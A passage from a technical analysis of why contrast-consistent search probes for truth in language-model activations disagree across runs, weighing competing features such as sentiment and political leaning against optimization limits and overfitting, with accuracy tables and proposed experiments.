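A diffuse spectrum is also compatible with incomplete optimization. In the earlier example, two equally strong features each had only two values, and the CCS loss had a separate minimum for each feature. Suppose instead that the scores follow a bell curve and paired scores are exact opposites. Scores along the two axes are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 4 and 3.8. The loss is then about 0.038 on the stronger axis and 0.039 on the weaker one, and it changes steadily between them, with no ridge. A run that starts near the weaker axis can move toward the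 better solution, but the slope is so shallow that it may stop before getting there. Plotting the scores along the leading eigenvectors would show which case applies, since two-valued features produce two clusters.

### How truth is spread across components

The next table lists the accuracy of each of the five principal components along which paired activations differ most, again for the answer token and in percent.

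| Dataset | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Best of 30 CCS runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 77 | 59 | 77 | 60 | 56 | 90 |
| COPA | 54 | 71 | 52 | 60 | 50 | 68 |
| RTE | 49 | 68 | 60 | 53 | 58 | 61 |

The first component alone reaches 87% to 100% on the five datasets where CCS is clearly stable, but on these three it either misses the correct answer or captures only part of the available information.

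For RTE, the second component is seven points more accurate than the best CCS run. Computing the component's CCS loss, with the best length and bias for that direction, would help explain why. If the loss is lower than the trained probes' loss, the optimizer missed a better solution. If it is higher, the optimizer may have worked well and the loss favored a less accurate direction.

On SNLI, two principal components each reach 77% accuracy. Principal components are uncorrelated across the data, so if the scores for each correct answer follow a bell curve, the two accuracies determine the accuracy of combining them. Weighting the two standardized scores equally gives about 94% accuracy with one relative sign and 50% with the other. The CCS runs range from 49% to 90%, so some failed runs may contain the right components with the wrong relative sign. This is a conjecture, but it would be easy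 to check by measuring how much of each run's direction lies along the two components.

### Sentiment and truth in COPA

Schouten and Bloem examined a competing direction in detail only for the COPA dataset, where each question describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects.

They looked at the examples with the most extreme scores along DRC's top eigenvector and found that the direction followed sentiment. Texts that chose an unpleasant option had high scores, and texts that chose a pleasant or neutral one had low scores. Two examples show why this does not answer the questions:

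- A smoke alarm went off. Burning dinner scores 3.1 and lighting a candle scores −2.2. The more unpleasant option is also the correct one.
- A shirt shrank. Pouring bleach on it scores 1.7 and putting it in the dryer scores −2.2. Here the more unpleasant option is wrong.

Events without a clear difference in sentiment had scores near zero for both options. This supports the sentiment interpretation, but the researchers inferred that interpretation from selected examples and did not test the scores against separate sentiment labels.

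The second eigenvector predicts the correct answer with 70% accuracy, practically the same as the best CCS run's 68%. If the test set has 200 questions, as in the original CCS experiments, the standard error of each figure is about three points.

This would fit a simple account in which most runs follow sentiment and a few find truth, but Schouten and Bloem did not compare the runs with the eigenvectors. The runs' median accuracy of 55% could come from sentiment, memorized questions, or a mixture of many weak features. Comparing the runs' answers with those of the eigenvectors would test the account. Runs that follow sentiment should agree with the first eigenvector on nearly every question once the signs match, and the 68% run should agree with the second.

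The case still shows that two meaningful directions can compete in ordinary data, without a planted word or opinion, but not that they cause the spread between runs.

### Other natural features that compete with truth

Canavan and colleagues found stronger evidence that a natural feature can replace the requested one. They used LIAR, a set of political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Every method they tested with Llama 3.1 8B, including CCS, agreed more with the labels for leaning when the prompt asked about leaning, and nearly all of them still did when it asked about factual correctness. The only exceptions were ensembles that combined many principal components, which suggests that information about factual correctness was present outside the leading component.

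The result was similar on a set of online comments. Even when the prompt asked only about sexual explicitness, most methods tracked toxicity about as much or more. On school math problems, the effect depended on the planted feature. Accuracy generally fell by more than ten percentage points when a character in the prompt endorsed one of the solutions. For most methods, it changed by less than five points with extra punctuation and less than two with a different grammatical tense.

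These results show that the data can cause CCS to learn a feature other than truth, but the experiments don't compare seeds, so they don't show why runs differ.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports 100 runs of CCS on the middle layer of Gemma 3, a Google model. Only 70 runs classified held-out factual questions with at least 90% accuracy, and the paper does not investigate why the other 30 fell short. Weak knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because the model's own answers to the questions were 99% correct when no conversation came first.

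The researchers discarded those 30 and tested the rest after long conversations. Many of these probes then did worse than chance, even on general factual questions. Runs that pass the same test may therefore still follow a feature that depends on context. Comparing the losses and answers of all 100 runs would be a good test of the explanations, because the discarded and remaining groups are both large.

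### Memorized questions and regularization

Overfitting could make runs differ even if there were no competing feature and every run minimized its training loss. The test losses above 0.20 in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* are a sign of overfitting. The original paper's plot for COPA, which used training questions, shows confident predictions, mostly near 0 and 1. Roger repeated the plot on test questions and found an additional bump near 0.5, where the probe often called both answers true or both false.

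The CCS loss has no labels to correct a wrong answer. If the two texts in a pair have opposite scores, the confidence loss pushes each score further toward the side it is already on. The starting vector can therefore determine the probe's answer, and training makes the probe more confident in it.

The earlier model of untrained probes, in which κ is the length of the truth part of a pair's difference divided by that of the noise, can show when this happens. Because the noise is spread over many dimensions, each question has its own nearly perpendicular noise vector. In a step of plain gradient descent from small starting scores, two forces act on the score of a question:

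- Its own difference pushes it further toward its current side, with strength 1 + κ².
- The other questions push it toward the correct side through the truth part they share, with strength n(2a − 1)κ², where n is the number of questions and a is the current accuracy.

Training corrects most of the wrong answers when the shared push is stronger than the question's own push, but when it is weaker, the probe tends to keep its initial answer. The table compares the strength of the two pushes for κ = 0.15.

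| Training questions | Starting accuracy needed for correction | Share of random starts that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 88% | Almost none |
| 600 | 54% | 53% |
| 2,400 | 51% | 87% |

With 600 questions, about half of the starting vectors are good enough that the push shared by all questions outweighs each question's own contribution from the first step. Runs from the other starting vectors may preserve many arbitrary answers. Both kinds of run can reach a very low training loss if the activations have enough dimensions, so choosing the lowest-loss run out of ten may not distinguish them. AdamW and the uneven spread of real activations would change the numbers but would not remove this competition between shared and individual contributions.

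Burns replied to Roger that the difference between training and test questions is less important for an unsupervised method, because one can always include the questions of interest in the training data. Adding those questions helps if they strengthen the shared signal. But if the probe memorizes them, their training loss can be low while the probe's answers to them still depend on the starting vector.

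Roger recommended more data or stronger regularization. Regularization favors short weight vectors, and a probe generally needs a longer vector to fit the separate noise of hundreds of questions than to use one strong shared feature. His standard weight decay of 0.01, with a learning rate of 0.01, was weak and would by itself shrink a weight by only about 10% over 1,000 steps. But removing the weight decay made the test loss much worse.

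His results do not establish that overfitting causes the spread between runs. He used easy datasets, on which the shared truth signal is probably strong enough to outweigh most memorization. Overfitting is a more plausible cause on COPA, which has only 500 questions. Llama 2 7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, more than enough to fit nearly any split of those questions.

Varying the number of questions and the weight decay on COPA and SNLI, with the same 30 starting vectors each time, would test whether memorization causes the disagreement. If it does, the runs should become more alike as either increases, until the decay is strong enough to prevent learning. If the runs instead keep forming the same few groups, with a low loss on new questions, several real features would be the better explanation.
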